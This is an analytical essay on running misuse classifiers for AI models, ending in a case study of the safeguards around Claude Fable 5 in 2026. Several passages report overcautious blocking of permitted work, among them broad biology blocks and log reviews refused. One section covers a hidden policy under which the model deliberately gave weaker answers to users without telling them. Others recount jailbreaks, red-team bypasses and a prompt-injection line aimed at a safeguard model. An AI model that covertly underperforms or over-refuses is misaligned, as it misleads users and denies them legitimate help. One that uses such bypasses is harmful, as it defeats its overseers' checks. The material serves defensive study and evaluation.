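Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge a single case, but it could weaken standards over time. If one company's model will find a certain kind of flaw for anybody, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a competitor's model gives attackers little they couldn't already get. Each company could then cite the others' models as a reason to treat its own jailbreaks as minor.

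Adding the scores could also give the same total to a simple, public method that helps attackers slightly and a secret one that helps experts a great deal. The two call for different responses, so a developer should publish all four scores with the level. Discoverability is the least stable score, because a secret method can become public overnight, and whoever finds it cannot know whether someone else already has.

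Another objection is that the developer grades its own failures. A high grade could bring bad publicity or pressure to withdraw a model, so the company has an incentive to give low scores. The rule against lowering a level helps only after someone has chosen the four scores. Independent graders would help more, and comparing their scores would show whether people using the scale agree. Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism.

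### When one success may be enough

Spam and fraud defences work largely by making attacks unprofitable. Suppose a spammer spends $10 to send a million messages and would earn $50 if all of them arrived. A filter that stops 90% of them cuts the income to $5, so the spammer loses money even though 100,000 messages get through.

Unlike a spammer, a person seeking help with a weapon may not need volume or profit. In the terms used by Dalvi and colleagues, the value of one success could exceed any realistic cost of disguise. A filter that lets through one such request in ten is therefore not as successful as a spam filter that misses one message in ten. This is the most important difference between the two fields, so years of success against spam are weak evidence that a misuse safeguard will prevent a catastrophe.

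Davies concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a harmful process may take many exchanges with a model. Suppose that a project needs 50 answers and each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards. The attacker would need about 1,000 attempts, and an account with about 950 blocked requests is easy to notice. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker would need only 50 requests and might never be flagged.

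Responding to attackers who adapt depends on how quickly the developer finds and fixes universal jailbreaks. If a project takes three months and the developer fixes the jailbreak after a week, the attacker has to find another method before continuing. Disguises also make the model's answers less accurate, which matters more in a long project. If a task had five steps, each as hard as the science questions that Anthropic used, and the attacker could not check any of the answers, the chance of getting all five right would be about 22% without a disguise and about 3% with the better of the two disguises.

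Repairing a safeguard after an attack is less effective in two cases. An expert may need only one missing detail. And an agent carrying out a computer attack can complete dozens of steps in a few hours, before anyone has read a report or released a patch. The jailbreaks that reportedly kept working through long tasks on GPT-5.6 are therefore a particular concern. The developer cannot count on repairing the safeguard in time for such attacks, so it needs to be able to stop a suspicious session while it is still running.

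Delaying attackers can be valuable even when a safeguard eventually fails. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning that a capability exists and attackers being able to use it easily. Software companies can use that time to fix flaws, and governments can use it to prepare for biological threats. The buffer shrinks as it becomes cheaper to build models with the same abilities, because some of those models will have weak safeguards or none.

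## Deciding who maintains, repairs and retires the safeguard

At the invented company, the researchers who built the classifier are the obvious people to retrain, test and patch it, but their job is research, and most of them will want to start the next project within a few months. If they leave only a trained model and a paper, the team that takes over will lack most of what it needs to keep the classifier working.

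The work also takes more people than a research budget allows for. Even if another model screens the flags first, reviewing those that remain takes about 28 hours a day, and the monthly samples add about 75 hours a month, so the company needs about six full-time reviewers. Keeping one engineer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four more people, though a cheaper rota could let engineers sleep until an alarm wakes them. The company also needs people to settle borderline policy questions and maintain the data pipelines.

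### Technical debt in a misuse classifier

Technical debt is the maintenance work that a software team creates for later by taking a shortcut now. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning often creates a very large amount of this work. Several of the causes they describe apply directly to a misuse classifier.

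One is entanglement, which they sum up as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a company combines two scores as Anthropic does, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the separate classifier, and flags any total above 0.5. An exchange with a probe score of 0.6 and a classifier score of 0.35 totals 0.49 and passes. The team then retrains the probe, which now gives the same exchange 0.7. The total rises to 0.54 and the system flags the exchange, although the team hasn't changed the classifier, the weights or the threshold.

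Other systems may also depend on a classifier without its owner's knowledge. For example, another team might restrict accounts based on how many flags they receive, so lowering the classifier's threshold would lock out more customers. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is, had this problem on a large scale. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw retrained the model without a public list of changes or any way to keep using an older version. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The order of a published ranking of 37 language models also changed.

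Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded language change. But researchers who compared old scores with new ones could mistake a change in the tool for a change in what they were studying. The documentation also did not mention that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text.

A feedback loop arises when a classifier's decisions affect its future inputs. Suppose the company treats past flags as a sign that an account is risky. One false flag raises the score of a security engineer's next request, which makes another false flag more likely. If the team then retrains the classifier on this data, the engineer's account looks riskier still. Counting only flags that a reviewer has confirmed would prevent most of this effect.

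Somebody also has to check hand-set thresholds after each retraining. Otherwise, a slight rise in the scores of harmless exchanges could double the company's 5,000 false alarms a day.

### How Google maintained its advertising filter

Some colleagues of the same engineers had already dealt with several of these problems. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google found and blocked adverts for things like counterfeit goods, phishing sites and malware. Such adverts were rare, as misuse is, and the people behind them kept changing their methods.

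Google trained separate models for different kinds of harmful advert and used a cascade for the hardest kinds. The engineers tried cascades with more than two stages, but tuning them took so much manual work that they settled on two.

The system blocked or allowed an advert automatically only when the models were confident, and trained experts could decide the rest. Google had tried cheaper crowd workers, but their labels were not good enough.

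The experts also had to label training examples, look for new tricks and measure how much the system missed. To divide their time, Google grouped adverts by language, by how likely they were to be harmful, and by whether they were new, recently blocked or still running. It decided how many to review from each group, then gave each advert in the group a priority:

priority = number of times shown / random number between 0 and 1

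The experts reviewed the adverts with the highest priorities. Suppose the highest priority among the unreviewed adverts was 50,000. An advert shown a million times was certain to be reviewed. One shown 1,000 times needed a random number below 0.02, so it had a 2% chance. If chosen, Google counted it as 50,000 showings, so that it also represented 49 similar adverts that nobody reviewed. This let Google concentrate on widely seen adverts and still get unbiased estimates for the whole group. Sculley and colleagues report that their sampling method increased the experts' effective impact by 50%, compared with drawing a separate sample for each purpose.

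A retrained model had to pass precision and recall tests before it went live. Google then monitored the model's inputs, its scores and the share of adverts it blocked, because a sudden change in any of these could mean that another part of the system had broken.

To avoid resetting thresholds by hand, the engineers calibrated each model to output an estimated probability that an advert was harmful. If 2% of the test adverts with a raw score of 7 were harmful, the model would output 2% for that score. A later version might give the same adverts a raw score of 9, but its output would still be 2%, so the threshold would stay valid. The engineers stored this calibration with the model, along with its training settings and the rules for filtering and labelling its data. A new owner could therefore retrain the model without guessing how the last person did it.

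Experts could also write rules by hand, which let Google respond within minutes of discovering a new kind of attack. These rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's effect, and Google removed any that stopped working. To check quality, senior experts repeated a sample of each junior rater's decisions, and a separate group of senior experts checked the results.

The paper is good evidence that a large company can run all these checks together. It is weaker evidence of how well they worked or what they cost, because the people who built the system wrote it, disguised the precision and recall figures, and gave no staff numbers. A misuse team could copy the sampling and calibration, but it could rarely refer a hard case to an expert while a user waits for a reply in a chat.

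### Six jobs that need an owner

The invented company should name one person and a deputy for each of the following jobs. In a small company, one person might hold several of these jobs.

| Job | What the owner decides | Likely result if nobody owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which requests count as harmful | Reviewers label the same request in different ways |
| Model | What data to use and when to retrain | Nobody can rebuild the classifier after its authors leave |
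| Threshold | How many false alarms to accept for each extra catch | The launch setting stays in place for years |
| Live service | Time limits, capacity and what happens when a check fails | Timeouts let traffic through without anyone noticing |
| Appeals | Which decisions to reverse, and how quickly | Complaints never reach the engineers |
| Incident response | When to wake people, and when the incident is over | Each team waits for another to act |

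The owner of the threshold should not be someone whose main job is to reduce customer complaints. Complaints come from false alarms, not from misses, so a manager who relies on them to set the threshold will probably keep raising it.

Appeals need an owner with the authority to correct a mistake for everyone it affects. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), VPNLab's summary of a report by 404 Media, says that some people lost their OpenAI accounts after using Codex to take apart software or devices to see how they worked. The first reports of bans date from 12 October. Two weeks later, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said that a fix was coming. That is a long time to lose an account by mistake, though the summary does not establish how many people were affected.

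### When the policy is text that the model reads

Like OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, its downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as input each time they classify something, so a developer can add a rule without retraining them. OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, or when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier.

The policy's owner can then change how the live system behaves by editing a document. This is convenient, but it removes the delay in which somebody might have noticed a badly worded rule. Each edit therefore needs a version number, a test on known examples and a quick way to restore the previous text, as a software change would.

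OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) uses two tests to compare several models that take a policy as input. In the harder test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The other test used ToxicChat, a public collection of requests to a chatbot.

| Model | Correct under all policies | F1 score on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
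| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, a general model | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| Larger gpt-oss model without the safeguard training | 32.5% | 76.7% |

The figures in the first column sound worse than they are. OpenAI does not say how many policies the test used, but if there were ten and a model had an independent 92.6% chance of being right on each, it would get all ten right only 46% of the time.

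The table does not include a conventional classifier, so it cannot show how much accuracy a company loses by switching to a written policy. OpenAI concedes that a well-trained classifier can have an advantage but does not quantify it. To measure the difference, the invented company would have to run both kinds of safeguard on its own test attacks and ordinary traffic, with each set to flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

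These models also write out their reasoning, which can help someone reviewing an appeal. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented material and may not reflect the policy the model received. The company using the model should therefore keep the exact policy text with each decision and not rely on the reasoning alone.

An attacker might also give the safeguard instructions, for example by adding a line that tells it to mark the text as harmless. OpenAI tested a related weakness in chat, where a user tried to make the model output a forbidden phrase. The attempts failed in about 73% of tests on the larger safeguard model and 51% on the smaller one, somewhat less often than on the models these were built from. The test involved no classification, so it doesn't measure how often a safeguard would fail, but the results are a good reason to include such attacks in a safeguard's tests.

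### The July 2026 Codex update

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the company's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses it can reach. When Codex needs to go beyond those limits, a second agent that follows a written policy can decide whether to allow it. This reviewer is mainly meant to stop Codex from doing things like leaking passwords or destroying data, so it is not strictly a misuse safeguard. But a bad change to its instructions can cause the same kind of trouble as a bad change to a misuse safeguard.

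On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for the reviewer. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an article on Daniel Vaughan's website, the reviewer then misclassified ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the previous policy on 13 July. Its release note, as quoted in the article, mentions "rolling back a prompting regression". This is good evidence that the new instructions were faulty, but the quoted note does not mention uploads, so the article is the only source for that detail.

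As the article argues, no set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt will be better than the old one. But if the account of the fault is right, trying the new instructions on a few hundred routine actions would probably have exposed the problem, because programmers upload code all the time. A wrongly denied action can also stop other work, because Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row.

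Four days is slow for repairing a safeguard that blocks people, though fairly quick for a software fix. If the invented company released an update that wrongly flagged another 1% of exchanges, the update would interrupt about 400,000 exchanges in that time.

Rolling back to an old version can also fail. In an outage that affected ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI reversed a faulty configuration and restored service, but a bug in its deployment system then let an automatic process reinstall the configuration, causing a second disruption. Service had fully recovered by about 4:58 a.m. Pacific time, when a research team would normally be asleep. The company running the safeguard should practise its own rollback and check that no automatic process can reinstall the bad version.

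### Who may loosen the safeguard or switch it off

The engineer on call should be able to roll back to the last tested version without asking anyone. The old version may lack a recent fix for a jailbreak, so immediately after rolling back, the engineer should rerun the tests for known attacks and restrict any ability that has become exposed.

The policy owner and the threshold owner should both have to approve raising the threshold or exempting a customer. The incident lead and a senior executive should both have to approve switching the classifier off, and it should come back on automatically after four hours unless they renew the decision. With the classifier off for four hours, about 17 harmful exchanges would get through instead of about one.

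Requiring two people will sometimes slow down a justified change. Returning to the previous version should deal with most emergencies, and the company can make narrow exceptions for the rest. In Codex, for example, a user can override a denial, but only for one exact action and one retry, and the reviewer can still refuse. Codex also gives an organisation's policy precedence over an individual user's settings.

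For every change, the company should record who asked for it and who approved it, the old and new settings, the reason, the expected effect on misses and false alarms, and the date the change expires. The people who make the changes should not be able to edit this record afterwards.

### Retiring a safeguard

OpenAI withdrew its tool for recognising AI-written text in July 2023, about six months after releasing it, because of its low accuracy. At release, OpenAI said the tool had caught 26% of AI-written text in a test and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 school essays came from AI, the tool would correctly flag 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the others. Users had known about the errors from the start, but they had no target or deadline from which to judge how long the tool was likely to last.

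Even widely used tools can be shut down. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and publishers such as the *New York Times* used it to moderate comments. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that the service will end on 31 December 2026 and that it will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to falling demand and advances in AI, not to poor accuracy. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study it after it closes.

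Some users learned of the closure by chance. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion of a plugin for the forum software Discourse, one person noticed the announcement while switching the plugin off.

According to Google's *Deprecation and sunset*, Google began deliberately failing some requests to an old shopping service in September 2026, to warn developers through errors in their logs before the full shutdown in early 2027. Retiring a misuse safeguard this way would be dangerous, because any product that fails open would answer the unchecked requests. The invented company should contact every team that uses the classifier's scores, and keep the classifier running until its replacement has passed a shadow run and blocked live traffic for a few weeks.

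Some developers also have legal reasons not to let a safeguard lapse. Companies can voluntarily use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the models with the most serious risks. Companies that sign it commit to suitable safeguards throughout a model's life, including ones robust enough to withstand jailbreaking. They also agree to review their safety framework at least once a year, assign clear responsibility for these risks and provide enough resources to manage them. The code does not prescribe a particular classifier or threshold, so a developer can replace one safeguard with another, but it would struggle to justify a period with neither in place.

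### A handover record for the invented service

The research team and the new owners should complete a record like this together before the researchers leave.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Misuse classifier, version 3, for all requests and answers on the general assistant |
| Traffic | 10 million exchanges a day, of which an estimated 100 are harmful |
| Accuracy at handover | 95% recall on known attacks; 0.05% false-positive rate, or about 5,000 false alarms a day |
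| Known weaknesses | Wrongly flags 4% of specialists' exchanges; recall on new kinds of attack is unknown |
| After a flag | Refuse and tell the user; restrict an account only after human review |
| If a check times out | Block very long inputs and all requests to models that could give serious help with a weapon; otherwise answer, save the exchange and check it later |
| Policy owner | Head of misuse policy |
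| Model owner | Lead safeguards engineer; the original researchers will answer questions for six months |
| Threshold owner | Head of safeguards, who has no sales or support targets |
| Live service owner | Operations manager, with an engineer on call at all hours |
| Appeals owner | Head of appeals; first reply within two days |
| Incident lead | Security duty manager |
| Permission to change it | On-call engineer may restore version 2; policy and threshold owners together may loosen it; incident lead and chief technology officer together may switch it off for four hours |
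| Other systems that use its scores | Account restrictions, appeals software and the monthly safety report |
| Files handed over | Labelled training texts, test attacks, training settings, calibration data and 90 days of logs |
| Regular checks | Flag rate every day, 200 planted tests every week, 400 random flags every month |
| Staff | Six reviewers, two policy specialists and six engineers who share on-call duty |
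| Last rollback practice | Version 2 restored in 12 minutes, last month |
| Retirement | Only when a replacement catches at least as many known attacks with no more false alarms; next review in 12 months |

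## Claude Fable 5: one set of safeguards from launch through revision

In 2026, Anthropic had to make most of the invented company's decisions about a single model, and it published its reasons for many of them. In April, it judged a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, it released a successor in two versions: Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, for the public.

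### The launch

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It gives no headcount and does not mention what the other teams had to postpone.

The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the cybersecurity safeguard as a probe followed by a separate classifier, a design based on the company's earlier cascade. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agent tasks because those make widespread misuse possible.

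When the classifiers flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Businesses that built software on Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason, unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's tests support this for writing attacks. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller when the models reproduced known flaws from a description, with Mythos 5 scoring 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scoring 78.1%. The fallback therefore withheld much more help with exploiting flaws than with finding them.

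Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure can't be compared directly with a flag rate per exchange. If every session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, a 5% session rate would mean flagging about 0.26% of exchanges. That is about five times the rate in Anthropic's earlier shadow run, which covered fewer subjects.

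Individual users' experiences also differed widely from the average. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist could expect a fallback in nearly every session. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but after testing, it doubted that this was enough. In one exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Six teams are too few to measure the effect, but the result suggests that the model could make up for missing expertise.

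The main alternative was to hold Fable 5 back until the biology classifier was more precise, which Anthropic later estimated would have taken weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the broad block left biologists little worse off, because the fallback gave them Opus 4.8, which they could already use. Programmers and other users got a better model sooner. The comparison is less favourable for a biologist who paid for Fable 5 expecting to use it for work.

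Businesses also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, even if they normally had an agreement that it would keep none. Anthropic wanted the data to find new jailbreaks, detect attacks spread over many requests and identify false alarms.

### The safety margin

Anthropic explains its caution with a diagram that arranges requests along a line, from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right. Ambiguous requests, such as those to find security flaws, are in between. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary on the line.

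Anthropic sets the classifier to block not only ambiguous requests but also some that are probably harmless. These additional blocked requests make up the safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold for blocking.

After the launch, Anthropic published the four groups into which it sorts requests about cybersecurity:

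| Group | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until the company can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
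| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, responding to a break-in | Allow, though some will fall within the margin |

In practice, the margin could cover much of the benign group. Log analysis is in that group, but Fable's safeguards blocked 21 of Cisco Talos's 31 early attempts to have the model review simulated logs.

The margin is also meant to keep weak jailbreaks from reaching harmful behaviour. In the diagram, a minor jailbreak gets past the boundary but reaches only the harmless requests just beyond it. A more serious one reaches a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak reaches a whole class of them. A wide margin gives the developer a chance to notice an attacker who is making progress before the attacker gets anything harmful.

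This reasoning assumes that jailbreaks move requests along the line gradually. An attacker may disguise a harmful request well enough to make it look clearly harmless in one step, and a wider margin would not stop it. The margin therefore protects better against harmful requests that the classifier classifies as borderline than against those it classifies as clearly harmless.

### Attacks before the launch

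Anthropic's launch announcement mentions more than 1,000 hours of outside testing in a bounty programme that produced no universal jailbreak. Most of that testing was on a different model, Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards. The public part of the programme received about 100,000 attempts, all against Opus 4.8, and two succeeded, each on a single task. The private part used Fable 5 and received 2,000 attempts, none of which succeeded. The attackers could not use highly automated methods or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

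Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This comparison is better evidence of improvement because the same attacker tried the same tasks on all three models.

The AI Security Institute made faster progress than the bounty hunters. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about computer attacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

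Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and it relied on finding and fixing jailbreaks before anyone could use them widely. The test results were fairly consistent with this, although the institute's testing was too short to show how long a complete jailbreak would take.

### Restrictions that users could not see

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic first chose to have Fable 5 give deliberately weaker help with requests about developing leading AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

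The company feared that Fable 5 could speed up work at other AI developers that might not have comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a classifier could also restrict people who ignored the terms.

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons for hiding the restriction in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, so Anthropic could release it quickly and with very few false alarms.

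The argument makes sense as engineering. Attackers can reword a request after a visible block, so the classifier has to cover many similar wordings, some of them harmless. If the block is hidden, it needs to recognise only the requests that people naturally make.

The objections were about trust and power. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access for research in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Notifying users addresses the first two objections but not Howard's.

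Hiding the restriction also made its mistakes hard to find. On the invented company's traffic, 0.03% would be 3,000 weakened answers a day. A researcher who received one by mistake might abandon a good idea because the model's code worked badly, and would have no reason to appeal. Complaints were therefore a poor way for Anthropic to check whether false alarms were as rare as it believed.

The restriction was only partly secret, because the system card disclosed that it existed. A large competitor could have looked for it by comparing Fable 5's answers with another model's, much as a customer found OpenAI's rerouting in a log. An individual researcher would have been less likely to check.

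On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It replaced the hidden response with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 and warned that users might get more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, but it kept the restriction in place. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also gave a national-security reason, to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own AI chips.

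Anthropic could have dropped the restriction altogether, as Willison wanted, and relied on its terms of service and reviewing logs. That would have avoided the false alarms but done less to stop people willing to break the terms.

Any rise in false alarms may have been temporary. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists AI development among the subjects with the lowest false-positive rates as of September. It doesn't give the rates themselves, so the visible version may still make more mistakes than the hidden one did.

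### The Amazon report and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within days of the launch. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic then had to restrict access for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States.

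The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. If it had already verified users' identities, it might have kept serving many Americans, but ordinary users would have had to hand over documents just to use a chatbot.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In the diagram's terms, the Amazon researchers had reached the safety margin and got help with routine defensive work.

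The government's reasons are harder to assess. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them only as concerns about AI safety and security, and Anthropic's account does not explain them further. An official might have reasoned that someone had beaten the safeguards within three days and that nobody yet knew what else the method could do.

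Anthropic's tests only partly address that worry. They are good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the method might have produced on harder targets. They also come from the company that the order affected.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others.

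The new classifier also flagged more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The severity scale it drafted afterwards gives the lowest grade to a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools, so by its own reasoning the company could have left the classifier alone. But refusing to change it would probably have prolonged the suspension, which was far worse for every user than some extra fallbacks.

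Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Officials could then raise an objection like this one before launch, when no customers depend on the model yet.

### Narrowing the biology block

Before it narrowed the biology classifier, Anthropic made each false alarm less disruptive. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* announced that biology requests blocked on Fable 5 would go to Opus 5. On the company's own tests, Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 in organic chemistry and 7.7 points higher on a group of protein tasks.

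A better fallback model also gives more help to anyone the classifier flagged correctly. Anthropic considered this acceptable because Opus 5 still had important weaknesses in long, independent research, which it thinks poses the greatest biological risk.

Anthropic changed the classifier in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

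People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The company described the 85% in August as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September as the fall in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is right, the revision may have made little difference to researchers.

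Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if the request falls outside the restricted subjects, which include dual-use research. A scientist developing a vaccine could therefore lose Fable 5's help every day without adding to the company's false-positive rate. Anthropic lists biology among its subjects with the lowest false-positive rates, but many legitimate researchers could still be unable to use the model.

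### Looser rules for cybersecurity

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people using the company's coding tool could expect the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session.

Part of the improvement came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Suppose the old safeguards had intervened 100 times in a given set of sessions, and 40 of those interventions had stopped someone from looking for flaws. Allowing that work would have cut the total to 60, and better classification would have had to remove only another 20 to reach the 60% reduction. Anthropic does not give the real split, so it is unclear from the 60% figure how much more accurate the classifier became.

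The change was reasonable because other models had caught up, even though Fable 5's identification of software flaws had contributed to its withdrawal less than three months earlier. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though far worse at exploiting them, and Opus 5's safeguards already let people scan source code. Blocking the same work on Fable would have hindered defenders and done little to stop attackers.

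Anthropic also relaxed its data retention rule. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which a business stores the records in its own cloud account and normally does any human review itself. The system was due to arrive in stages from the autumn. Until then, eligible businesses could use Fable with no data retention. This addressed a common customer complaint, but for some months Anthropic would have no stored records from those customers to search for attacks that its classifiers had missed.

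### The safeguards in late 2026

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that restrictions first used on Fable now also apply to the cheaper Opus line. Opus 5.5 is more capable at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable's, along with checks on AI development.

| Model in use | Flagged for cybersecurity | Flagged for biology | Flagged for AI development |
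|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | An Opus model answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback | No fallback |

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. If they covered only what the user typed, an attacker could put a harmful request in a file and ask the model to follow it. But a search result can trigger a fallback during harmless work, and the user may not know which text caused it. Switching back to Fable may not help, because the same text is still in the conversation.

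Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flag then pauses the conversation so they can edit the message. When Anthropic blocks a request before the model has written anything, it charges for the request if it was flagged for biology, distillation or AI development. It says this disrupts coordinated attacks, presumably because each failed attempt then costs money. It does not charge for the equivalent cybersecurity blocks, which is fairer to users because false alarms are more common there.

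Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need more than these safeguards allow to two verification programmes for access to Mythos.

### Access for verified professionals

The Cyber Verification Program is for people doing defensive security work. In September, it offered certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions but did not yet include any Mythos-class model. That probably explains why Fable's safeguards blocked Cisco Talos's log reviews even though Talos was a member of an Anthropic programme. Membership does not automatically cover new models. Existing members got a less restricted Opus 5 as soon as it came out, but Anthropic later listed Opus 5.5 as unavailable in the programme.

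The Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved researchers use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, while the safeguards on other subjects remain. At the June launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join a biology access programme within weeks. By 1 September, it had enrolled the first participants in the new programme, in partnership with the US government, but had not yet opened it to scientists generally. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations. By November, Anthropic had expanded both programmes.

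Professional biologists therefore waited longest for relief. The August revision helped people with everyday questions, which the classifier could learn to recognise from the text alone. It could do less for virologists, whose legitimate requests may look the same as dangerous ones. Opening the verification programme at launch would have helped them more, but Anthropic would have had to vet applicants while still finishing the safeguards.

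### Whether the revised safeguards miss more

Anthropic's announcements report fewer interruptions after each revision, but none gives recall before and after. If Anthropic had only moved the same classifier's boundary to flag fewer requests, recall could not have risen and might have fallen. But it retrained the biology classifier, and a retrained classifier can flag fewer harmless requests while catching more harmful ones, so recall could have risen or fallen.

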